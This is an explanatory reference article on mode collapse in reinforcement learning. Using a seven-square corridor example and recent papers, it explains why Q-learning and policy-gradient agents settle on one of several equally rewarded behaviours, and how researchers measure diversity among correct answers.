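# Mode collapse in reinforcement learning: why a policy settles on the first behaviour that earns reward

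## Several good behaviours, one learned policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Many tasks have more than one good solution. For example, a maze may have two exits, and a map may allow six valid colourings. An agent trained on such a task tends to settle on one solution, often the first it found. Researchers call this mode collapse. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) trace the term to generative adversarial networks, an earlier technique for producing images and other data, whose output often covered only a few of the varieties in the training data. They describe the same narrowing in learned behaviour.

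### A corridor with two rewards

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of seven squares, numbered from −3 to 3. It starts in the middle, on square 0, and can step left or right. Reaching either end gives a reward of 1 and finishes the episode. Every other step gives 0. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is called a sparse reward. Here, it gives the agent no sign of progress until it reaches an end.

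*Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to the field sets out the standard vocabulary, which also describes the corridor. A state is a complete description of the situation, here just the number of the square. An action here is a step left or right. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, usually a probability distribution over the actions. When a neural network supplies the policy, it computes a score for each action, called a logit. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of those terms over all actions. With two actions, equal logits give probabilities of 50/50, and a gap of about 2.94 gives 95/5. No finite gap gives a probability of exactly zero, so a policy that has almost stopped going to the left end may still go there once in a million episodes.

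The return is the total reward over an episode. Most formulations multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the third step counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The direct walk to either end therefore returns 0.81, and a walk that turns back once and takes five steps returns about 0.66. Learning aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

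For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Theoretical work often treats the whole answer as a single action, as *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) does. The problem then becomes one choice among many complete answers.

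### What counts as a different behaviour

A mode is one of several distinct behaviours that earn reward on the same task. The number of modes depends on which behaviours count as distinct. In the corridor the natural count is two, one for each end. Every path could also count as a separate mode. Three five-step paths lead to the right end alone, and there are infinitely many paths in total because the agent can turn back any number of times. Either count is valid, and the choice depends on what one wants the alternatives for.

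Two correct outputs from a language model can differ in the final answer, in the reasoning that leads to it, or only in wording. *MS-TTRL* (2026) distinguishes the first two as diversity of valid outcomes and diversity of reasoning. Ordinary mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so all correct derivations count as one mode.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, make the choice explicit. In their benchmark, ModeBench, a program labels each output either as a failure or with the mode it belongs to, and two correct outputs share a mode exactly when their labels agree. For graph colouring a new mode is a different valid colouring. For Countdown, a game of reaching a target with given numbers, it is a different calculation, though writing 9 + 6 for 6 + 9 does not count.

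How a mode is defined can change the findings. One ModeBench task is to write a short Python function that returns a divisor of each of several numbers, and two functions count as different modes if any of their returned divisors differ. The researchers also tried a coarser rule that treats a divisor and its partner (3 and 6, for the number 18) as the same. Under this rule, one training method's lead over another shrank from 0.43 to 0.08 distinct correct answers per eight attempts on the second difficulty level with the standard prompt.

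### Collapse, success and entropy

Let P be the probability that a policy succeeds, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares of its successes that fall in each mode. Collapse is a concentration of these shares. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) defines it as a shift during training onto a substantially smaller effective set of valid modes, at the expense of modes that had non-negligible probability at the start. So a policy that never visited the left end has not collapsed by continuing to avoid it.

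Suppose the corridor episode ends after three steps, and the untrained policy moves left or right with equal probability at every square. Of the eight equally likely sequences of steps, one reaches the left end, one reaches the right end, and six fail, which gives P = 0.25 and shares of 50/50. If training brings the agent to an end every time, half the time on each side, the policy has learned successfully without collapsing, because probability has moved from failures to successes and the shares have not changed. If training instead leads to the right end 95% of the time and the left end 5%, the policy has both improved and collapsed.

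Entropy, which many researchers use to watch for collapse, can fall without the policy losing a mode. It measures how uncertain a distribution is and equals the sum of −p ln p over all outcomes. In the corridor, the untrained policy has eight equally likely sequences and an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. The balanced trained policy has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, so it has lost two thirds of the entropy but no modes. Yu and colleagues explain this by splitting entropy into parts. Their formula assigns 0.56 of the original 2.08 to uncertainty about whether the agent succeeds, 1.34 to variety among its failures, and only 0.17 to variety among its successes. For language models, they divide the last part into variety between solution strategies and variety in how the model writes out one strategy, so a model that standardises its wording loses entropy but keeps its modes.

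Token-level entropy, the figure that training software usually logs, is an even less direct measure of variety, since it averages the uncertainty about each next token. It can rise while the variety of answers falls. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared a small model before and after a long RLVR run known as ProRL. Its token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Answer entropy includes wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, so part of the fall comes from fewer mistakes. The comparison is good evidence that token entropy is a poor gauge of answer variety, and weaker evidence that correct solutions disappeared. In the corridor, an agent that flips a coin on squares 0 and 1 but always turns back from square −1 will always finish at the right-hand end, even though it is undecided at more squares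 than an agent that picks a side at the start and walks straight there.

### Equal rewards leave the choice open

Why does reward maximisation not protect the second mode? Because the second mode adds nothing to the score. If every success earns 1 and every failure 0, the expected reward is

J = P × (q₁ × 1 + q₂ × 1 + …) = P,

since the shares sum to 1. They drop out entirely. Once the policy always succeeds, J = 1, the highest value possible, and this holds for any division of the successes whatsoever. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove this for RLVR and spell out what follows: a policy that always gives the same correct answer, a policy spread evenly over all correct answers, and every mixture in between are equally optimal. Discounting does not break the tie in the corridor, because both direct walks return 0.81 and so does any blend of them. The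 textbook version is that tied actions are all optimal, and that some optimal policy always exists which never randomises.

When two behaviours earn the same reward, a policy that splits 50/50 between them has the same expected return as one that splits 100/0, so the objective permits collapse without requiring it. Sinha and colleagues blame expected return itself, including in their title, but with tied rewards their argument can only be about training, where small differences in probability grow from one update to the next.

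Suppose instead that the rewards are unequal, with 0.9 at the left end and 1 at the right, and let p be the probability of going left. Without discounting, J = 0.9p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.1p, which is highest at p = 0. In general, a weighted average equals its largest value only when all the weight is on the best option, so even a gap of a thousandth makes a mixture suboptimal. With discounting, a difference in distance has the same effect. If the left end were one square further away, its return would be 0.729, compared with 0.81 for the right end. In such tasks the optimal policy uses only the single best behaviour. If someone wants variety there, the problem is either the objective or training that settled on the wrong mode.

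### Measuring concentration

d'Aliberti and colleagues propose pairwise correct-mode diversity, or PCMD, the probability that two correct answers to the same prompt belong to different modes:

PCMD = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …).

For a 50/50 split this is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. For 95/5 it is 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 0.095. The maximum for m modes is 1 − 1/m, or 0.5 for two modes, so values from tasks with different numbers of modes are not directly comparable. PCMD is undefined for a policy that never succeeds, and estimating it requires at least two correct answers per prompt.

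Another measure is the effective number of modes, which Yu and colleagues compute as e raised to the entropy of the shares. It is 2 for the even split and 1.22 for 95/5. This measure is one of the Hill numbers, a family from ecology. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Hill numbers as equal to the plain count when the shares are even and smaller as the shares concentrate. d'Aliberti and colleagues use a different Hill number, 1/(1 − PCMD), which is 1.10 for 95/5. Both measures are called "effective modes", so it is worth checking which one an author means.

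Language-model papers most often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, or 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ for independent attempts at one prompt. In practice P is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns against substituting the observed success rate because the result is consistently too low. The unbiased method draws a larger pool of answers and computes the fraction of k-answer subsets that contain a correct one. With one correct answer in a pool of ten and k = 5, this gives 0.50, while the naive formula gives 0.41.

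A related metric, distinct@k, is the expected number of different correct modes among k attempts. The three corridor policies compare as follows under the three-step limit.

| Policy | P | PCMD | e to the entropy | pass@8 | distinct@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained coin-flipper | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| Trained, 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Trained, 95/5 | 1.00 | 0.095 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

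From the first row to the last, the policy loses most of its balance between the two ends, yet pass@8 and distinct@8 both rise. The chance of reaching the left end at least once in eight attempts falls from about 0.66 to 0.34, while the chance of reaching the right end rises from about 0.66 to almost 1. Their sum, distinct@8, therefore rises slightly. Between the last two rows, pass@8 does not change. Both metrics are useful, but they mix accuracy with diversity, so either can rise while the policy collapses.

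### When the loss matters

If someone bricks up the right end and the policy does not change, the 50/50 agent still succeeds half the time, while the 95/5 agent succeeds only 5% of the time. Lochab and colleagues prove that an even split gives the best protection against the worst case. An adversary who can disable any s of m correct answers will choose the most probable ones, leaving at most (m − s)/m of the probability on the rest, and only the even policy reaches that bound. Someone who knew which routes were likely to fail would do better with an uneven split.

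Mode collapse also makes repeated sampling less useful. Users of language models often draw many answers and keep the best. If a policy splits its successful answers 95/5 between two modes, the rarer mode takes twenty successful draws on average to appear, compared with two under an even split. Something similar happens across sets of questions. On a puzzle task called leg_counting, Wu and colleagues found that the ProRL model solved 28% of questions in one attempt, while the model it started from solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the ProRL model solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%. These figures count questions with at least one correct answer, so they show that the ProRL model solved fewer questions when given many attempts, but they don't measure the number of modes within a question.

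One solution may also be better than the others without the agent having discovered this yet. If the agent settles on a left end worth 0.9 before it has properly tried a right end worth 1, its policy is suboptimal under the objective it was trained on.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that committing to one behaviour can be a mistake when the reward imperfectly reflects what people want. Suppose one end of the corridor is actually worthless, and nobody knows which. With a single attempt, every split has a 50% chance of reaching the good end, so spreading out doesn't help. With two attempts, an agent that always goes right still has a 50% chance of reaching the good end at least once, while the 95/5 agent has about a 55% chance and the 50/50 agent has a 75% chance. The advantage of spreading out depends on having several attempts as well as on doubt about the reward.

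Collapse is often harmless, though. Wu and colleagues note that concentration is useful where only one answer is correct, and a second phrasing of the same proof usually adds little. Yu and colleagues reserve the term "harmful collapse" for cases where the loss of modes coincides with worse results when many samples are drawn or on unfamiliar problems. D'Aliberti and colleagues point out that more modes are not inherently better, since an alternative that passes the checker may still be riskier or more expensive to carry out.

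## How temporal-difference learning builds a path to the first reward found

Both ends of the corridor give the same reward, so the agent's choice between them depends on how it learns. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, an agent estimates how much reward it can expect from each situation. It corrects each estimate using the reward it receives plus its estimate for the next situation. The best-known TD method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989.

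### The Q-learning update

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The entry estimates the discounted return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After every step the agent knows the reward r and the next state s′, and it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state and counts as 0 if the episode has ended. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. With α = 1 the new estimate replaces the old entry, and with α = 0.1 the entry moves a tenth of the way toward it. The quantity in brackets is the TD error.

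The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. The greedy action is the one with the highest entry, but an agent that always takes it may never test the alternatives. Many agents therefore use ε-greedy exploration. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives a common form, in which the agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all actions, including the greedy one. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the greedy action 95% of the time and the other 5%.

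### Before the first reward

Suppose every entry in the table starts at zero. The agent steps from square 0 to square 1 and receives nothing, and the table holds zeros for both actions there. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the table does not change. The same is true of every step before the first reward. If the agent breaks ties at random, it takes a random walk that reaches an end in nine steps on average and is equally likely to reach either one. If the ends were ten squares away, the walk would take a hundred steps on average.

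In a table, unvisited entries keep their starting values, which is why some designers set those values optimistically to make untried actions look attractive. A neural network uses shared parameters for all its estimates, so training on one state also changes the estimates for others. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a long stretch without reward therefore harms learning. Their example starts with small random estimates. Each unrewarded step pulls one estimate towards γ times another small estimate, and eventually all of them shrink towards zero, including those for states the agent has never seen. When the agent then reaches a new and useful state, such as one where another agent opens a door, the update's target is zero and the network already outputs roughly zero. With almost no error to correct, the network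 learns almost nothing about how the new state connects to the rest of the environment.

This argument is based on the update rule. The main experiments of Ndousse and colleagues don't test it directly because they used a different kind of algorithm. The argument suggests that when a network reaches its first reward, its value estimates may guide it elsewhere even less than its random starting values did.

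### Value spreads from the first reward

Suppose the agent reaches the left end first, with α = 1 to keep the arithmetic short. Only the last step of the episode has a non-zero error, so only the value of moving left from square −2 changes, to 1. When the agent next steps from −1 to −2, moving left from −1 becomes worth 0.9. When it later steps from 0 to −1, moving left from the start becomes worth 0.81. The value moves back one square per successful episode.

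Because the values spread slowly, the agent can still reach the right end in later episodes. In the second episode the entries for squares −1 to 2 are still zero, so the agent wanders there and has a 40% chance of reaching the right end before it touches square −2. In the third episode it has a 25% chance of doing so before it touches square −1. From the fourth episode on, it walks straight to the left. Ignoring ε-greedy exploration, the probability that it never reaches the right end is therefore 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. In this small corridor, the end found first has a large advantage, but that doesn't always keep the agent from reaching the other.

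Faster learning removes that chance. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) describes a variant that stores a whole episode and then applies the updates from the last step to the first, so a single success can carry the value back to the start. In the corridor with α = 1, a greedy agent trained this way would head left from the second episode onwards and would never see the right end. Backward replay greatly reduces the experience needed when there is one goal to find, but here it makes the agent commit after a single success.

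The bias towards the first reward comes from feedback between values and behaviour, not from the update rule alone. Q-learning updates only the states and actions that the agent tries, and the agent mostly tries those that already have a high value. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) analyses value iteration, which instead applies a similar update to every state at once, using known rules of the environment. The values again start at zero and spread one step per sweep, so a goal eight steps away needs eight sweeps. In the corridor, value would spread from both ends at the same speed and meet at the start after three sweeps, with 0.81 on each side.

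Zhai and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents on a small Pacman game with rewards only for winning and losing. The greedy policy won 0.6% of games after 1,000 training episodes and 89.5% after 1,500. This sudden improvement fits the idea that value has to travel back to the start before it can change the agent's opening moves, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

### Every detour learns the way back

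Suppose the agent has visited every square except the right end, and its updates have fully spread the left end's value to the squares in between. With γ = 0.9, its table looks like this.

| Square | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0 (never tried) |

The entries for moving right also derive from the reward at the left end. At the start, moving right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.656, because the estimate includes one step right, one step back and then the usual walk to the left. At square 1, going back is worth 0.729 and continuing right is worth 0.590. The agent turns round at every square, even at square 2, where one more step right would earn the full reward of 1.

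The squares on the right don't start out this way. The first time the agent steps onto square 1 after learning the left route, its values for squares 1 and 2 are still zero, so it chooses at random there. A random walk from square 1 reaches the second reward, at the right end, before square 0 with probability 1/3. If the agent returns to square 0 first, that step raises the value of moving left from square 1 to 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and from then on square 1 also points left. Later detours do the same for square 2. Each failed detour therefore makes the next one less likely to reach the second reward.

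Once both squares point left, the agent moves right only when it explores. The probability of three such steps in a row is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. Including episodes in which the agent turns back partway and then recovers, the chance per episode is 1 in 6,860.

Finding the right-hand end once also isn't enough to change the agent's route. Moving right from square 2 is now worth 1, but the agent still prefers to go left from square 1. It has to explore as far as square 2 again before moving right from square 1 becomes worth 0.9. It then needs another exploratory step from the start before moving right from square 0 becomes worth 0.81, which only equals the value of the first route.

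Dann, Mansour and colleagues study the same weakness more generally in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022). They point out that ε-greedy agents mostly collect data close to their current greedy policy. In the worst case, their bound on the number of episodes an agent needs to discard a poor policy grows by a factor of A/ε for each extra step in the episode, where A is the number of actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, three steps together give a factor of 20³, which is again 8,000. Many practical problems are much easier, because a slightly better policy often lies close to the current one, so the agent can improve in small stages.

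However, their theory doesn't help when the two ends are equally good, because it measures how easily an agent can discover that another policy earns more. If the agent already goes left and no other policy earns more, the guarantee holds even if the agent never finds the right-hand end.

### A small reward nearby and a larger one far away

An agent that settles early also earns less if the undiscovered reward is larger. Jensen simulated Q-learning on a grid with two goals, one worth 20 and the other worth 50. An agent that explored with some positive ε was more likely to discover the goal worth 50, while a purely greedy agent could get stuck going to the goal worth 20. Jensen used a learning rate of 1 and notes that the effect was less reliable at lower rates, which made all the agents explore more. On another grid, with one goal beside a cliff, more exploration lowered performance because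 the agent fell off more often. The right amount of exploration therefore depends on whether there is a better reward to find, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, work out this trade-off exactly in a model of animal foraging. A forager lives on a line of sites numbered from 0 to d. Site 0 gives a reward of 1 for every time step spent there, site d gives a larger reward R, and the sites between give nothing. The forager starts at site 0 and doesn't know about the far reward. It stores one value per site and replaces the value of each empty site it visits using

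Q(s) = γ × max Q(s′),

where s′ ranges over the site itself and its neighbours. When the forager first reaches a rewarding site, it immediately assigns that site the long-run value of staying there.

Before the forager finds site d, each visited site s has a value of γˢ/(1 − γ), which falls with distance from site 0. At every empty site, the forager therefore steps towards the small reward with probability 1 − ε/2 and away from it with probability ε/2. After it reaches site d, the sites it revisits take new values that rise towards the large reward, and the two probabilities swap. This requires γᵈR > 1, so that the forager is patient enough to prefer the large reward from anywhere on the line. Learning therefore reduces to a random walk biased towards the small reward until the forager finds site d, and towards the large reward afterwards.

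Wolfe and Plotkin give formulas for the average time to the discovery and for the share of time the forager later spends at the large reward.

| ε | Steps to find it, 3 sites away | 6 sites away | 10 sites away | Time at large reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,230 | 29 million | 3.8 trillion | about 90% |
| 0.3 | 180 | 33,800 | 35 million | about 70% |
| 0.5 | 46 | 1,444 | 118,000 | about 50% |

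With an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, doubling the distance from 3 to 6 makes the search almost 7,000 times longer. A higher rate makes the search much shorter, but the rate in this model never changes, so the forager keeps wandering away from the large reward after finding it.

The best exploration rate balances these two drawbacks. With R = 2.5 and a distance of 10, the forager does best by never exploring. Raising R to 5, or shortening the distance to 5, makes an intermediate rate best. As the distance grows, the best rate first rises, because the forager has to travel further against its learned preference. Beyond a critical distance it drops suddenly to zero, because the forager loses more reward by searching than it gains. The reward needed to justify exploring grows more than proportionally with distance, except at the shortest distances.

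Wolfe and Plotkin also prove that at any distance d of two or more, a tiny amount of exploration is worse than none. The loss from leaving site 0 is proportional to ε, while the chance of making d steps in the right direction shrinks like εᵈ, which is far smaller when ε is small. So a forager that started with an exploration rate of zero and adjusted it gradually would go back to zero, even where a much higher rate would earn more.

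The model is deliberately simple. It has one dimension and fixed rewards, and its agent decides separately at each step whether to explore. Wolfe and Plotkin acknowledge that real foragers sometimes commit to a whole trip, which may work better. The Go-Explore method uses a similar idea, first returning to a distant state and only then exploring.

### When Q-learning finds the true values

Q-learning nevertheless comes with a strong guarantee. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, prove that every entry in the table converges to its true value with probability 1 under the following conditions:

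- The states and actions are finite in number, and the agent keeps a separate table entry for each combination.
- The rewards are bounded, and the discount factor is below 1. (The result also extends to undiscounted tasks in which every episode is certain to end.)
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

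The last condition lets an entry move as far as necessary while noise averages out. The learning rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy it. The corridor has no noise, so a constant learning rate works there too.

The requirement of endless visits means the agent cannot stay ignorant of the right end forever. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this is a strong condition, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. An agent with ε fixed at 0.1 meets the condition because every sequence of moves keeps a positive probability. But designers often reduce ε during training. Suppose ε falls as 1 divided by the square root of the episode number, and the agent already prefers to move left from every square. The expected number of episodes that begin with three exploratory steps to the right is then about 0.33, even over an infinite run, so the agent may never again explore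 far enough to the right even though it never stops exploring.

Even when the guarantee applies, convergence can be too slow to be practical. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) includes an experiment in which the estimates had not converged after 20,000 updates under one gradually shrinking learning rate, although in theory they eventually will. A policy read from the table before the estimates converge can still reflect which reward the agent happened to find first.

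### Exact values still leave a tie

If the agent does learn every true value, its table gives moving left and moving right the same value at the start, 0.81. Watkins and Dayan note that the true values are unique even when there are several optimal policies. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (2026) describes this with a set of optimal actions for each state. In the corridor, that set has two members at the start and one at every other square, so there are two optimal policies that don't randomise. Both are consistent with the table, so something other than the learned values has to determine which one the agent follows.

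When two actions are equally good, a detail of the code often decides which one the program recommends. In dmokran's forum post *State-Action value fails to find optimal policy*, a student on a machine-learning course set equal rewards at both ends of a corridor and a 50% chance of moving in the wrong direction, which made the two actions identical at every square. The program always recommended going left, and the student suspected a bug. A reply explained that both directions were equally good and that the code simply checked left first.

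Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested tie-breaking rules on a small problem with two equally good policies. The agent settled on one policy when it took the lowest-numbered tied action and on the other when it took the highest-numbered one. The effect is more severe when there are more ways to succeed. An open grid of five by five squares has 70 shortest paths between opposite corners, and an agent with exact values and a fixed tie-breaking rule uses only one of them.

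Random tie-breaking, which Vamplew and colleagues describe as usual in Q-learning, would preserve both routes in the corridor only once their estimates are exactly equal. Suppose α = 0.1, the estimate for the left route has practically reached 0.81, and the agent has just learned that moving right from square 1 is worth 0.9. Moving right from the start is still valued at 0.656. Each further try closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 0.81, which brings the estimate to 0.756 after ten tries and 0.809 after fifty. Since both estimates approach 0.81 from below, the route the agent has practised more stays slightly ahead. A greedy agent therefore keeps going left until the computer stores both estimates as the same number.

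*Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* assumes that every state has a single best action, better than the others by some positive margin. This assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but it excludes tasks with several equally good behaviours.

### Discounting turns near-ties into a strict ranking

Exact ties are also easily broken, because a single extra square on one side lowers that route's value from 0.81 to 0.729. With γ = 0.99 the two values would be much closer, at 0.980 and 0.970, but a greedy policy always picks the larger value, so it would take the shorter route every time in both cases. Zhai and colleagues prove more generally that in predictable environments with a reward only at the goal, the greedy policy takes a shortest path. It never takes a longer route, even one that earns the same reward and that someone might have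 wanted to keep.

Discounting can also make an agent prefer a smaller reward because it is closer. With γ = 0.9, one extra step outweighs any reward advantage smaller than 11%, so an agent that knows about both rewards will choose a reward of 1 over a reward of 1.1 one step further away. With γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to about 1%. A designer who adds a discount factor to speed up learning may therefore unintentionally determine which behaviour the policy settles on.

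The preferred reward can change with the starting point. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, suppose γ = 0.9 and the large reward is worth 2 per step and is ten sites away. A forager that has found both rewards then heads for the small one from sites 0 and 1 and for the large one from everywhere else. Similarly, an agent that has learned the true values in the original corridor goes right from squares 1 and 2. But if every episode starts on square 0 and ties go to the left, the agent will almost never go right, even though it has learned both behaviours.

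Choosing actions probabilistically keeps routes of nearly equal value in use. Jensen describes a policy that applies the softmax function to the action values multiplied by β, which controls how strongly the agent favours higher values. With β = 10, the agent splits its choices about 69% to 31% between actions valued at 0.81 and 0.729, and about 52% to 48% between actions valued at 0.980 and 0.970. The drawback is that the agent also sometimes turns back when doing so is useless. One square into the better route, with values of 0.9 for continuing and 0.729 for turning back, it would still turn back about 15% of the time.

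Removing the discount creates a different problem. Chang and Bansal study tasks in which only the probability of reaching the goal matters, not the length of the path. In the corridor this would make every action on every square worth 1, including steps away from either end, because the agent could always turn round later. A greedy agent could walk back and forth between two squares forever, since all its actions would have the same value. Chang and Bansal avoid this by restricting their method to environments where an agent cannot postpone the end of an episode indefinitely. In the corridor, the discount gives the agent a reason to finish, but it also rules out any route that is even one step too long.

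## Why policy-gradient updates favour what is already frequent

Unlike Q-learning, a policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. It samples behaviour from the current policy (on-policy sampling) and changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. This method has its own tendency to settle on one behaviour, even when the agent has already found every reward, nothing is discounted and the updates contain no noise.

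### The exact update for a one-step choice

Suppose the agent makes a single choice among a few outcomes. Outcome i has reward rᵢ and a probability pᵢ set by a softmax, so the expected reward is J = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …. The advantage of an outcome, aᵢ = rᵢ − J, is how far its reward is above or below this average. The quantity subtracted from the reward, here J, is called the baseline.

When the agent samples outcome k, the basic update raises k's own logit by aₖ(1 − pₖ) and lowers every other logit i by aₖpᵢ, all multiplied by the learning rate. If aₖ is negative, both changes reverse. The agent samples each outcome k with probability pₖ, so the average change in logit i is

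pᵢaᵢ − pᵢ × (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …) = pᵢ(rᵢ − J).

The sum in brackets is zero, because advantages measured from the average must average to zero. The factor pᵢ remains because an outcome can earn credit only when the agent samples it.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) start from this standard formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. For problems with many states, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) multiplies the same expression by the share of time the policy spends in the given state. A policy that mostly walks left in the corridor therefore learns slowly on the right, both because it rarely visits those squares and because it rarely moves right once there.

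The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. With very small steps, it changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Sinha and colleagues prove this equation as their main theorem, and most of what follows depends on what it implies in particular cases.

### Two equally good outcomes

Suppose a policy produces success A with probability 0.3, success B with probability 0.2 and failure with probability 0.5. Each success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the expected reward J is 0.5 and both successes have an advantage of 0.5. The logit of A rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and that of B at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The log-ratio of A to B therefore grows at 0.05, even though the two outcomes are equally good.

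If there is just one way to fail, both successes become more likely at first. A's probability starts growing at 21% per unit of time and B's at 16%. A gains more of the probability that failure loses, and this increases its lead in the next update.

In general, two successes that each earn 1 have a log-ratio that grows at

(1 − J) × (p_A − p_B).

The second factor creates the feedback, making A's lead grow faster as it gets larger. The first factor, the remaining probability of failure, works against this. Once the policy almost always succeeds, neither success is much better than average, so neither gets much reinforcement. If the two successes start out exactly equally likely, exact updates keep them equal, but in practice random sampling breaks the tie.

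### How far the drift goes

The race between these two factors decides how unequal the successes become. The following calculation is this reference's own derivation, not a published result. Let f = 1 − J be the probability of failure, and let q be A's share of the successes. With a single failure outcome, the softmax equations give

df/dt = −f² × [(1 − f)² + p_A² + p_B²].

Late in training f is small, and the bracket is close to c = 1 + q² + (1 − q)². The solution is then f ≈ 1/(ct), so the probability of failure falls in inverse proportion to time. The log-ratio grows at f(2q − 1), which is now (2q − 1)/(ct). Adding this up over time makes the ratio itself grow as

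t to the power (2q − 1)/c.

Near a 60/40 split the exponent is 0.2/1.52, or about 0.13, so doubling the training time multiplies the ratio by only 1.1. The exponent rises as A pulls ahead, so the ratio grows without limit, and an unequal start ends in complete collapse if training goes on forever. But the exponent never exceeds one half, so the ratio grows as a slow power of time rather than exponentially.

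The result depends heavily on the number of ways to fail. Repeating the same method with failure spread evenly over a very large number of wrong answers comes closer to a language model's situation. Both cases in the table start from the example above.

| Success rate | Time, one way to fail | A's share, one way to fail | A's share, very many ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 60% | 60% |
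| 90% | 9 | 69% | 88% |
| 99% | 66 | 83% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 560 | 93% | 99.9% |

When there is only one wrong answer, much of the improvement comes from lowering its logit, which raises the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. When there are very many wrong answers, each is so rare that its logit hardly changes, so the policy improves almost entirely by raising the logits of A and B, and it raises A's faster. In that case, by the time the policy succeeds 90% of the time, B's probability has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.10, even though B still earns the full reward every time.

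The drift fades as 1 − J becomes small, but the policy can lose most of its diversity before then, while it is still learning to succeed.

### A better outcome that starts rare

The factor pᵢ can also favour the wrong outcome. Suppose the best outcome earns 1.0 but starts with a probability of only 0.01, the second-best earns 0.9 and starts at 0.49, and failure earns 0 and starts at 0.50. The expected reward is 0.451. The best outcome has the larger advantage, 0.549 against 0.449, but its logit rises at a rate of only 0.0055, while the second-best outcome's logit rises at 0.22, forty times as fast.

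Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. The failures pull the average reward below 0.9, so the worse outcome earns more than average and keeps becoming more likely. As it does, the best outcome becomes rarer relative to it, and the policy learns the best outcome even more slowly.

The trap does eventually open. When failure has practically vanished, only two outcomes remain. Let p be the probability of the best one. Its advantage is now 0.1(1− p), and the other's is −0.1p, so the log-ratio moves in its favour at

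p × 0.1(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0.1p = 0.2p(1 − p).

This is always positive, but by then p is tiny. Solving the equations for this example shows that p falls to a minimum of around 0.0003 at a time of about 9,000, and that the best outcome does not become as likely as the dominant one until about 35,000. With a learning rate of 0.4, reaching that point takes nearly 90,000 updates. For most of them the expected reward is almost exactly 0.9, so anyone watching the training curve would conclude that learning had finished.

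Mei, Xiao and colleagues ran a similar case with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.4. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal within 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000 updates to get away from the second-best outcome. They also derive when the recovery begins in three-outcome problems like this one. The best outcome starts to gain on the runner-up once it is sufficiently more probable than the worst outcome, by a factor of

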